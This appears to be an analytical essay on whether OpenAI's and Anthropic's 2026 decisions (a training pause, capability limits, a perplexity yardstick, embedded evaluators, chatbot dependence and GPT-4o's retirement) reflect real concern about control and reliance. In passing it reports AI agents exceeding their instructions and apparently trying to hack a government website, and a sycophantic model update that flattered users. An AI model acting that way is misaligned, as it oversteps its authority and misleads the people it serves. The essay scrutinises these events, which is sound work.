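Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days, counting from the incident on 20 September. Condon reports that OpenAI decided to pause on 25 September, which would make it six days.

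OpenAI's pause covered a fairly wide range of work inside the company. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) lists training, evaluation and any running of the newest models that involved tools. ChatGPT and the service other companies use to build on OpenAI's models continued as normal.

Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports, but they gave no figure. Part of that cost was the training run in which the incident happened, which OpenAI said it would replace with a new one instead of restarting. Outsiders don't know how far that run had got, so the company may have lost anything from a few days of computing to a good part of a model.

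OpenAI also pays continuously to monitor its models at work, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing that the monitored work uses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Because the company pays for monitoring every day, it has more opportunities to save money by quietly giving it up than it would with a single halt.

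In an interview that Fortune published on 15 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company should not train or deploy models without a credible case that it could control and monitor them, and that it must be willing to pause. Ten days later, OpenAI announced a pause. Altman hadn't specified what would trigger one, but the company did roughly what he had promised.

Outside checking was weaker. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the judgement to OpenAI. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI may have been confident too soon, though it had at least given access to people who were free to report bad news.

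The pause is decent but not conclusive evidence that fear of losing control shapes some of OpenAI's decisions. A company that cared only about its reputation would also have had reasons to stop. Hours before announcing the pause, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites.

The pause did not address dependence, and OpenAI never suggested that it would, but dependence could make the next pause harder. OpenAI could stop its internal work without cutting off any customers. If it found a serious fault in a model that hospitals depended on, however, it would have to choose between leaving the fault in place and leaving the hospitals without the model. A company that wants to remain able to pause therefore has a safety reason to care whether its customers can manage without its models.

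### What OpenAI released before and after

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time, about three weeks before the pause. Stratechery published *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* the day after the announcement. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI had determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, and it had extended its monitoring to all of the model's tool use. It released the model to the public roughly four weeks later.

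On 18 November, OpenAI listed the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). This was seven weeks after training resumed and about eleven weeks after the first Astra. The same day, Altman told the DealBook Summit that a handover to AI would be a terrible idea.

Someone can oppose AI government and sell a better coding assistant without contradicting themselves. But judging by the dates, the pause might have delayed GPT-6.2 by only a week or two, or not at all if the halted work belonged to a later model.

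Fortune reported in September that an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Holding a system back is weak evidence of restraint, because companies always have work that isn't ready to sell.

### The proposal to limit superintelligence

On 30 November Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to the same.

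They want labs to agree on limits that could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Labs would have to prove that safeguards are in place before each threshold. Where the first threshold is set should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

If labs agreed on a threshold, a lab about to train a model beyond it would first have to show, for example, that its monitors could still catch a model that was hiding what it was doing. If the monitors couldn't, the lab would wait. The proposal would therefore constrain labs, contrary to Downes's reading of it as no limit at all.

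But Altman and Brockman didn't say what the first limit should be. Constantin notes that they also didn't say who would check that labs complied or what would happen to those that didn't. Neither Constantin nor Landymore, who made fun of the proposal, mentions a date by which the labs should agree. Without a specific limit and a deadline, nobody can tell whether a company has exceeded the limit or whether the agreement is late.

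First proposals are often vague, and this one may have been meant to leave the details to negotiation. OpenAI has also argued that shared rules are needed so that careful labs don't fall behind, which is a reason not to adopt a strict limit alone. But so far OpenAI has given up very little by making the proposal. It could have named a provisional limit for its own models and invited the other labs to join.

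One phrase in the proposal bears on dependence, though perhaps by accident. If doctors, engineers and officials were losing their skills, the gap between AI and people would widen even if AI did not improve. If the limit depends on that gap, the proposal implies that the labs should then hold AI back.

The limit would depend on how the labs measured human capabilities. A surgeon who operates brilliantly with AI and poorly without it has become more capable by one measure and less capable by another. If the labs measured people with their AI tools, growing dependence would look like growing ability and justify a higher limit. If they measured people working alone, dependence would lower the limit. For the proposal to protect anyone from dependence, Altman and Brockman would have to measure people working without AI, and they would need a way to do that.

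### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI suggests measuring AI's side of the gap by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for perplexity eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He describes modern AI as built mainly on training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, an enormous amount of data.

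A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. Let p be the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over a long text:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of this average. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

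Pachocki's scores come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports the abilities Pachocki associates with each level. The perplexities below assume he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
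| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 1.97 to 2.01 | New abilities that nobody yet has tests for |

GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and the model that solved open problems gave it about 47%. The increase looks small because much of any text is easy to predict, and a model that has already learnt the easy parts can improve further only on the hard ones.

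The scores have also been falling much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, log-perplexity would take five or six months to fall from 0.76 to the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, compared with about three years at the older rate.

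Pachocki admits the measure has several weaknesses. Labs use different test data, so their scores aren't directly comparable, and a score doesn't show how well a model will do any particular job. Nobody knows the lowest possible score for a given body of text. Near that minimum, a very small improvement might bring a large jump in ability.

His most awkward caveat for a limit is that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without improving its perplexity. A lab could stop just short of the threshold and then make its model much more capable through better training in reasoning, while still keeping to the letter of the agreement. Labs would also need common test data, which models could memorize if it were published in advance.

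Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a commentator, Tenobrus, who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for setting the pace but prefers it to computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently.

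OpenAI gave up some competitive advantage by publishing the scores. Pachocki writes that doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for making a real sacrifice. But a company that plans to sell shares to the public may not mind everyone seeing how fast its models are improving. Both motives are possible, so the publication is modest evidence of concern about control.

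Perplexity doesn't measure whether people could do without a model. A country could come to depend on a model that scored 0.91 if it put the model in every tax office and laid off the staff, while only a few mathematicians used one that scored 0.70.

### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) a few hours before OpenAI's proposal. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that the industry needs to slow down enough to get through the present stage safely. He also outlined legislation and announced steps that Anthropic was taking on its own.

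Anthropic has put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Landymore reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if the safeguards aren't ready by January.

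EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay covers only this model's pretraining, not the rest of Anthropic's research. Accounts differ on whether Anthropic also held back finished models. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay in training.

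Anthropic's decision is in one respect better evidence of concern than OpenAI's pause. OpenAI stopped after an accident and may have been reacting to embarrassment, while Anthropic had no comparable accident that week. Anthropic also gave up more time, at six weeks. If its models are improving as quickly as OpenAI's, six weeks of progress at the recent rate equals about ten months at the rate of 2022 to 2025.

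However, Amodei's essay also explains how such steps can make up for what a company loses by taking them. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He sees this as a way to get rivals to copy the practice, and it may well work. But if caution attracts talented staff, a company loses less from a six-week delay than it appears to, and one that cared mostly about recruitment might also choose to delay.

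Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve future ones, to slow recursive self-improvement. If every generation had to wait 14 days before working on its successor, there could be at most 26 a year, however quickly the AI worked. Amodei previously called for 60 days, which would allow six. He acknowledged that Anthropic's own wait was much shorter.

The rule would matter less at a slower pace of development. If a lab produces a new model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would stretch the interval to 104 days at most, and a 60-day wait to 150. The real effect would be smaller, since the lab's older models would keep helping in the meantime. So the rule is a mild restriction now, but it would become a serious one if AI began to build its successors in days, which is presumably the case that worries Amodei most.

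Neither step has much to do with the public's dependence on AI. A six-week delay might postpone it by about six weeks, and better security for model weights would not help a firm that can no longer do its own accounts. The waiting period does require Anthropic's researchers to go two weeks without using the newest model to develop its successors. This slightly resembles the benefits office whose staff decide one claim in fifty by themselves, although the researchers can still use the previous model.

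### The evaluators inside the companies

Only people working inside a company could see when it starts pretraining and whether it waits 14 days. In the first part of his essay, published earlier in the autumn, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators access like that of employees, and he reports that the evaluators have begun work.

In *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, Anthropic said it had given this access to six METR staff members, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

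OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It admitted three groups that evaluate AI systems, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, as well as Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since an evaluator who finds a flaw in a company's security shouldn't publish how to exploit it before it is fixed. But readers can't judge what was redacted, and after a three-month delay, the model a report covers could already be out of use. It would help if evaluators always disclosed how much a company had removed and how long it had made them wait.

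The choice of evaluators is somewhat reassuring, because a company looking for a friendly inspector would probably not have picked Transluce. In September, two months before OpenAI let it in as an evaluator, Transluce had publicly said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote.

Admitting evaluators does well on three of the signs. Anthropic promised it first, both companies gave up some control over what the world learns about them, and the resulting reports are public. But the evaluators are there to look for dangerous behaviour and weak safeguards, not to check whether customers could easily stop using the models. Someone with the same access could study dependence, for instance by finding out whether a company tracks how many customers have dismissed the staff who used to do the work its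 models now do.

### Faster research and restricted releases

The companies have taken these steps while handing more of their research to AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that models that could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier now write most of the software at the leading AI companies. Pachocki says AI now also contributes ideas for pretraining methods. 杨 reports that Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, and that safety techniques probably won't keep up.

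This is also a kind of dependence. A lab whose engineers have stopped writing code can still stop using its models, but each month without them is harder than the last. So the people who would have to decide on a pause are coming to rely on the models they might need to pause. Of the steps described here, only Anthropic's 14-day wait addresses this problem, and only slightly.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that both companies were slowing some releases and offering models to selected partners first, but that "neither is stopping". The companies prefer to call this "pacing", which is a fair description, since neither has claimed to be doing more.

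Slower progress gives schools, employers and governments more time to adapt, which could reduce dependence a little. Restricting a release keeps people from coming to rely on a model, but if a lab and a few partners use it in the meantime, they gain an advantage over everyone else. Altman named this fear in the same remarks as the fear of dependence. A delay before training avoids this problem because nobody has the model yet.

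OpenAI's general statements, by contrast, lean towards wide access. Its *Built for broad benefit* promises to help people pursue their own goals and to increase their capabilities. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports on a note in which Altman and Pachocki reject a future where everything is fully automated. Both statements come close to the subject of dependence, but neither commits OpenAI to withholding a product that would leave people less able to manage alone.

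A release decision that did address dependence might be a guarantee to keep each model running for ten years, so that a customer who had built a payroll system on it wouldn't have to accept whatever replaced it. A company could also publish the weights of models it retires, so that customers could run them without its permission. Publishing weights would conflict with safety, however, because the company couldn't take the model back if someone found a dangerous use for it. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to guard the weights more closely.

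## What the companies decided about users who come to rely on chatbots

In early 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice that it was retiring GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Some had built their working habits around it, and others thought of it as a friend. Some users would have welcomed a guarantee that a model would keep running for ten years. Enough people already depend on chatbots for researchers to study the dependence, and OpenAI has made several decisions about it that affected its income.

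### How many people rely on chatbots

OpenAI started studying emotional attachment in the autumn of 2024, when some of its safety researchers joined a team at MIT. According to a New York Times account reproduced by the MIT Media Lab, the company had never looked into the subject before.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to analyze more than 3 million conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. It focused on people who talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared some of the heaviest users with a random sample. Most people used ChatGPT in neutral or practical ways, and a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality. Only a minority in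 either group considered it a friend, and that minority may be overrepresented because people chose whether to answer the survey.

The same collaboration ran a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally expressive voice) with a topic (personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked). They measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, based on how much people felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they were without it. The average after one week was 1.45, close to the minimum.

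People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial more dependent on it, lonelier and less sociable, even after accounting for how they were at the start. But the researchers didn't decide how long anyone used it, so lonely people may have talked to it for longer. The randomised comparisons are more reassuring. Among people who spent equal time with ChatGPT, those using either of its two voices became slightly less dependent than those using text. Personal conversations led to slightly less dependence than open-ended ones, but slightly more loneliness.

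People who used the expressive voice spent about 40% more time with the chatbot than people who used text (6.2 minutes a day versus 4.4). If longer use causes dependence, comparing people who spent equal time with the chatbot hides part of the voice's effect on dependence. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people better or worse off.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, some for two weeks and the others for one day. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, who also saw more people in person. Among the 442 who answered a survey two weeks later, that group was still less lonely. General well-being didn't change. Since 84% of participants used ChatGPT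 mostly for productivity, few can have been giving up a companion. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked the AI.

The two-week group also spent about as much time working as before, which suggests that most of them could do without AI, at least for that long. But Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so someone who couldn't get through a week without it probably wouldn't have applied.

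Shi and Fang (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that people often come to seek emotional support from a chatbot by accident, while using it for something else, much as colleagues become friends. They cite a study, done with OpenAI, in which people had five-minute conversations about personal issues every day for 28 days. Participants' preference for seeking support from humans fell by 10.3%, and their preference for AI rose by 11.6%. If Shi and Fang are right, a company that watches only for lonely people seeking a companion will miss many users who become attached.

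OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. Platformer calculated that this was about 1.2 million people, based on more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI warns that such rare cases are hard to count and that its system flags some people wrongly. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 users who weren't attached, these errors would make up two thirds of the estimate. The true number would also include any cases the system missed.

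Anthropic has studied reliance more directly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. (Mrinank Sharma, the lead researcher, resigned from Anthropic in February.) The researchers counted reliance as severe when a user seemed unable to function without the AI, for example by saying they couldn't get through the day without it. Anthropic reports severe reliance in about one conversation in 2,500 and severe emotional attachment in about one in 1,200. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 40,000 showing severe reliance.

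These figures are for conversations and OpenAI's are for people, so they don't show which company's users are more attached. One very attached person may have dozens of conversations a week. Sharma and colleagues were looking mainly for distorted beliefs, values and actions. They deliberately don't treat every loss of skill as harmful, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Their figures would probably not include an accountant who had forgotten how to do accounts without Claude and didn't mind.

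Using chatbots for emotional support is far more common than being unable to stop using them. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for emotional support or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies which found that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence doesn't establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

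### The flattering update of April 2025

A month after the MIT trial came out, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, and OpenAI believes the new score and other changes together weakened the main score that had limited flattery. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because a small group of users who tried it liked it.

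OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It acted quickly and withdrew a model that test users had liked. But the update had become an embarrassment by then, so a company worried only about its reputation might have done the same.

The launch decision is more revealing than the withdrawal. OpenAI had people researching emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of its pre-release checks. At least some people at the company were concerned about reliance, but it had no procedure by which their concern could stop a launch.

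Anthropic's later study suggests why users' ratings are a poor guide here. People were more likely than usual to give a thumbs-up to conversations that could have distorted their beliefs, values or actions. When they seemed to have acted on the AI's advice or words, their ratings were generally lower than usual, although people who had adopted false beliefs still gave favorable ratings. A company that trains its models on immediate approval could therefore increase reliance without intending to.

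OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when tests with users looked good. It had earlier promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The promise to block launches would be hard to keep because it applies to models that users like. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI is keeping it unless the company tells them which launches it has blocked.

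### Break reminders and return visits

On 4 August 2025 OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) compares them to similar reminders on video streaming services and social networks. In the accompanying post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." The company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do.

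OpenAI also said that it looks at whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, since this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Returning does show that, but people also come back daily to something they can't do without. Someone who asks ChatGPT to approve every email before sending it might spend only ten minutes a day on the site and never see a reminder, and OpenAI's measure would count this person as a success.

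ChatGPT's break reminders are weak evidence that OpenAI is concerned about dependence, because OpenAI gave up perhaps a few minutes of some people's attention by adding them. Only OpenAI knows whether people take the breaks. It would learn more by tracking how many users could still do a task on their own after a year of asking ChatGPT to do it, though it might not want to publish a falling number.

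### The removal and return of GPT-4o

Three days later OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which upset many users. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the old model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says that only paying subscribers got GPT-4o back.

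Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that people's attachment to particular models seemed stronger than their attachment to earlier kinds of technology. *AI lovers grieve loss of ChatGPT's old model*, Briefly's republication of a Guardian report, quotes him as saying that suddenly removing models people "depended on in their workflows" was a mistake. He had therefore acknowledged his users' dependence more than a year before he spoke of the public's fear of it.

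The reversal shows that these users still had some bargaining power, because they could cancel their subscriptions. Free users had less leverage and didn't get GPT-4o back. OpenAI had not promised beforehand to restore the model. Doing so was kind to those who missed it, but it also protected the company's revenue, so a company with no concern about dependence would probably have done the same.

### Tests for reliance and a warmer model

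In October 2025, when it published its estimate of attachment, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. Of the four signs that a concern shapes decisions, the clearest here is specificity, because a test for emotional reliance has few other uses. The commitment also supplies some of what was missing in April. How much OpenAI gave up depends on whether a bad result can delay a release, and the announcement doesn't mention a score that would.

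Publishing the estimate also brought OpenAI unwelcome headlines about a million attached users. The company could have withheld it, as most companies presumably would have.

The following month OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer and more conversational. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) noted that this would be pleasant for most people but could be dangerous for those who were isolated or vulnerable. OpenAI had a commercial reason for the change, as customers had complained that GPT-5 was cold. A warm chatbot doesn't have to flatter people, and it can still tell someone to call their sister. But a company whose main concern was reliance would have wanted to know how the extra warmth affected the 0.15% before giving it to everyone.

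### Retiring GPT-4o for good

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, though businesses and programmers could still use it through the API, the service for building on OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models offered the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. The percentage understates demand, because it appears to count all users, including free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o.

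When OpenAI retired the old model from ChatGPT, it risked losing some loyal subscribers but no longer had to maintain the model. It cited low use and better replacements, reasons any software company might give for retiring an old product. OpenAI didn't say it was protecting people from a model that encouraged attachment, though the retirement could be seen that way.

Users who took the advice to switch may soon have had to switch again. OpenAI said it had shaped GPT-5.1, among other models, around their feedback, but its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o. A user can adapt to one change of model, but someone who forms a bond with each new version, or builds a working routine around it, has to start again whenever OpenAI retires it.

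### Advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, the month Zoë Hitzig resigned over the plan. In August 2025 the company had argued that its interests matched its users', because people ChatGPT helped would choose to pay for more. Advertising weakens that argument, because users who never subscribe now bring in money by coming back often.

Now that ChatGPT carries advertisements, OpenAI's statement that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks is more informative, provided the company keeps to it. Before then, ignoring clicks cost OpenAI very little, but now it could mean turning down revenue. OpenAI could let outsiders check by publishing how long and how often users who see advertisements use ChatGPT, compared with similar users who don't. If use rose only among those who see them, customers would have reason to wonder what the company was optimising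 for.

Advertising pays for a free version of ChatGPT, which people with little money can use. But it also makes them more reliant on the company without giving them more bargaining power, since they have no payments to withhold.

### The adult version

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's CSET told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had probably seen strong demand for such content, which she considered a form of emotional engagement with the models. xAI's Grok and companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai already catered to that demand, so OpenAI risked losing customers if it did not.

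OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's erotic feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Decoder reports that the company's well-being advisers had unanimously opposed the feature, and that OpenAI wanted to wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. OpenAI's age checks also misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate could have given about 12 million of them access.

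This is the best evidence so far that worry about users' attachment affects what OpenAI sells. The company gave up a product it had announced and people wanted, and attachment was among its reported reasons. But investors also objected, the age checks didn't work, and a scandal involving children could have been ruinous. OpenAI also closed its video app, Sora, in the same week, so it may have been cutting back generally. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had shelved a companion product that its investors liked and whose age checks worked.

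### What the written rules say about reliance

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In October 2025, OpenAI made explicit in its document, the Model Spec, that ChatGPT should support and respect users' real-world relationships. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they prefer talking to AI. ChatGPT replies kindly that it wants to add to what other people offer, not replace it, and asks what makes talking to people harder.

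Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, has a more general test. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude can simply write it. If the person has said they want to improve, Claude should help them learn. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, it should give that support and also help them find other sources.

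The test is a good one because it covers practical reliance as well as emotional attachment and doesn't treat every convenience as a problem. It also gives the right answer in some cases where users' immediate ratings don't, such as when people sent messages Claude had drafted and regretted it at once.

But people's answers depend on what they reflect on. A GPT-4o user in 2025 might well have endorsed relying on it every evening, but might have answered differently after considering that OpenAI could withdraw it at two weeks' notice. For the test to cover dependence, people would have to think about what happens when the price rises or the model changes, and Claude would sometimes have to raise these concerns about Anthropic.

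After three years of using Claude for the accounts, a small firm's owner may endorse the arrangement mainly because there is no longer a decent alternative. An endorsement given for that reason counts for less than one given at the start.

Each person can endorse only their own reliance on a chatbot. Many people's reasonable choices can still leave a country dependent on one company, even though no single conversation with Claude would look wrong.

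Both documents also guide what a model does in a conversation, but many of the decisions that make people dependent are made outside the conversation. ChatGPT can encourage someone to see their friends, but it can't stop OpenAI from retiring the model they talk to or selling advertisements beside the conversation. Anthropic would go further if it applied its test to its own decisions and asked, before each change of price or model, whether customers would still endorse having relied on it.

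### Whether the models follow them

In OpenAI's own tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance, automated graders judged that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the August version. OpenAI also estimates that unwanted responses in such conversations fell by about 80% in ordinary use.

Clinicians saw a smaller change, finding 42% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o in a separate comparison of 507 responses. The two results aren't directly comparable because each used a different older model. Still, a model's ratings from an automated grader can improve faster than its ratings from psychiatrists. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on the sensitive subjects they assessed.

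Some of the improvement also reversed an earlier decline. The original GPT-5 seemed colder than its predecessors, but The Washington Post's *ChatGPT-5 hasn't fully fixed its most concerning problem* reports that it set fewer boundaries than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and was half as likely to suggest talking to a human when users revealed something vulnerable. These results come from researchers at Hugging Face, who tested GPT-5 on more than 350 prompts.

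Anthropic's evidence about Claude comes from the month before the company published the constitution, so it doesn't test whether Claude follows that document, but it does show obstacles to the rule's success. In the worrying conversations, people usually asked for what they got, with requests such as "write this for me" or "tell me what to do", and Claude tended to comply. Some of the most reliant users avoided other kinds of support even though the AI recommended them, so a model can follow the rule without changing what the person does.

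Anthropic also found that, among conversations users rated, the share that were worrying grew between late 2024 and late 2025, though it couldn't tell whether the cause was the models, the users or who chose to give ratings. It acknowledges that its safeguards mostly assess single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these findings about its own product. But it says only that studying patterns across a user's conversations could help, and sets no date for doing so.

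### Adults' choices and the harm of taking a model away

OpenAI justified its plans for an adult version by "the principle of treating adults like adults", which has some force. People are free to spend their evenings on television or online games, or to stay in disappointing marriages, and it would be rather presumptuous for a company to refuse to sell them a friendly chatbot for their own good. The review of 12 studies strengthens the point, because it is hard to justify overriding people's choices to prevent an addiction that nobody has yet shown to exist.

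*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) quotes Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who says that attachment to a chatbot is "not problematic per se" and can give people a sense of security that makes them more resilient. But he warns that the company can then hurt them by changing the product.

De Freitas and his colleagues studied that danger in 54,861 posts on Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT. In the 30 days after Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38%. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, the share on the ChatGPT forum rose from 20% to 33%. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed this kind of loss also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". People who post on these forums are probably more enthusiastic than most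 users, and their posts can't establish a diagnosis, but some of them express more than ordinary annoyance at an update.

Zhao and colleagues' finding that people became less lonely without AI doesn't necessarily contradict this, because their participants had volunteered, were paid and knew that they could have it back after two weeks. The GPT-4o users had the model taken away by a company, with no assurance that they would get it back.

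Lack of choice seems to have been a large part of the grievance. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes an analysis of 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27% showed emotional attachment, but the researchers concluded that the forced switch was the main driver of the collective protest.

Respect for adults' choices supports giving customers more control over when and how they leave, rather than leaving everything to the company. Without having to decide whether anyone's attachment was healthy, OpenAI could have given a year's notice, kept GPT-4o for existing users while closing it to new ones, or made it easy for users to take their chat history and instructions to a competitor.

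However, keeping an old model running can also harm the users attached to it. GPT-4o flattered people more than its successors did, and clinicians preferred its successors' answers to emotionally reliant users, so keeping it available would have continued to expose the people who loved it to these flaws. Once many people are attached to a model like that, both keeping it and retiring it cause harm. A company has much better options before release, when nobody is attached yet and acting on a tester's feeling that something is slightly off would only delay the product.

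Regulators can cause the same harm. Replika made its change after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors, and adults in other countries lost a companion because of it. A regulator that forces a company to change such a product could also require it to warn users first and phase the change in, unless the danger is urgent.

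## Whether competition leaves a company free to act on its concern

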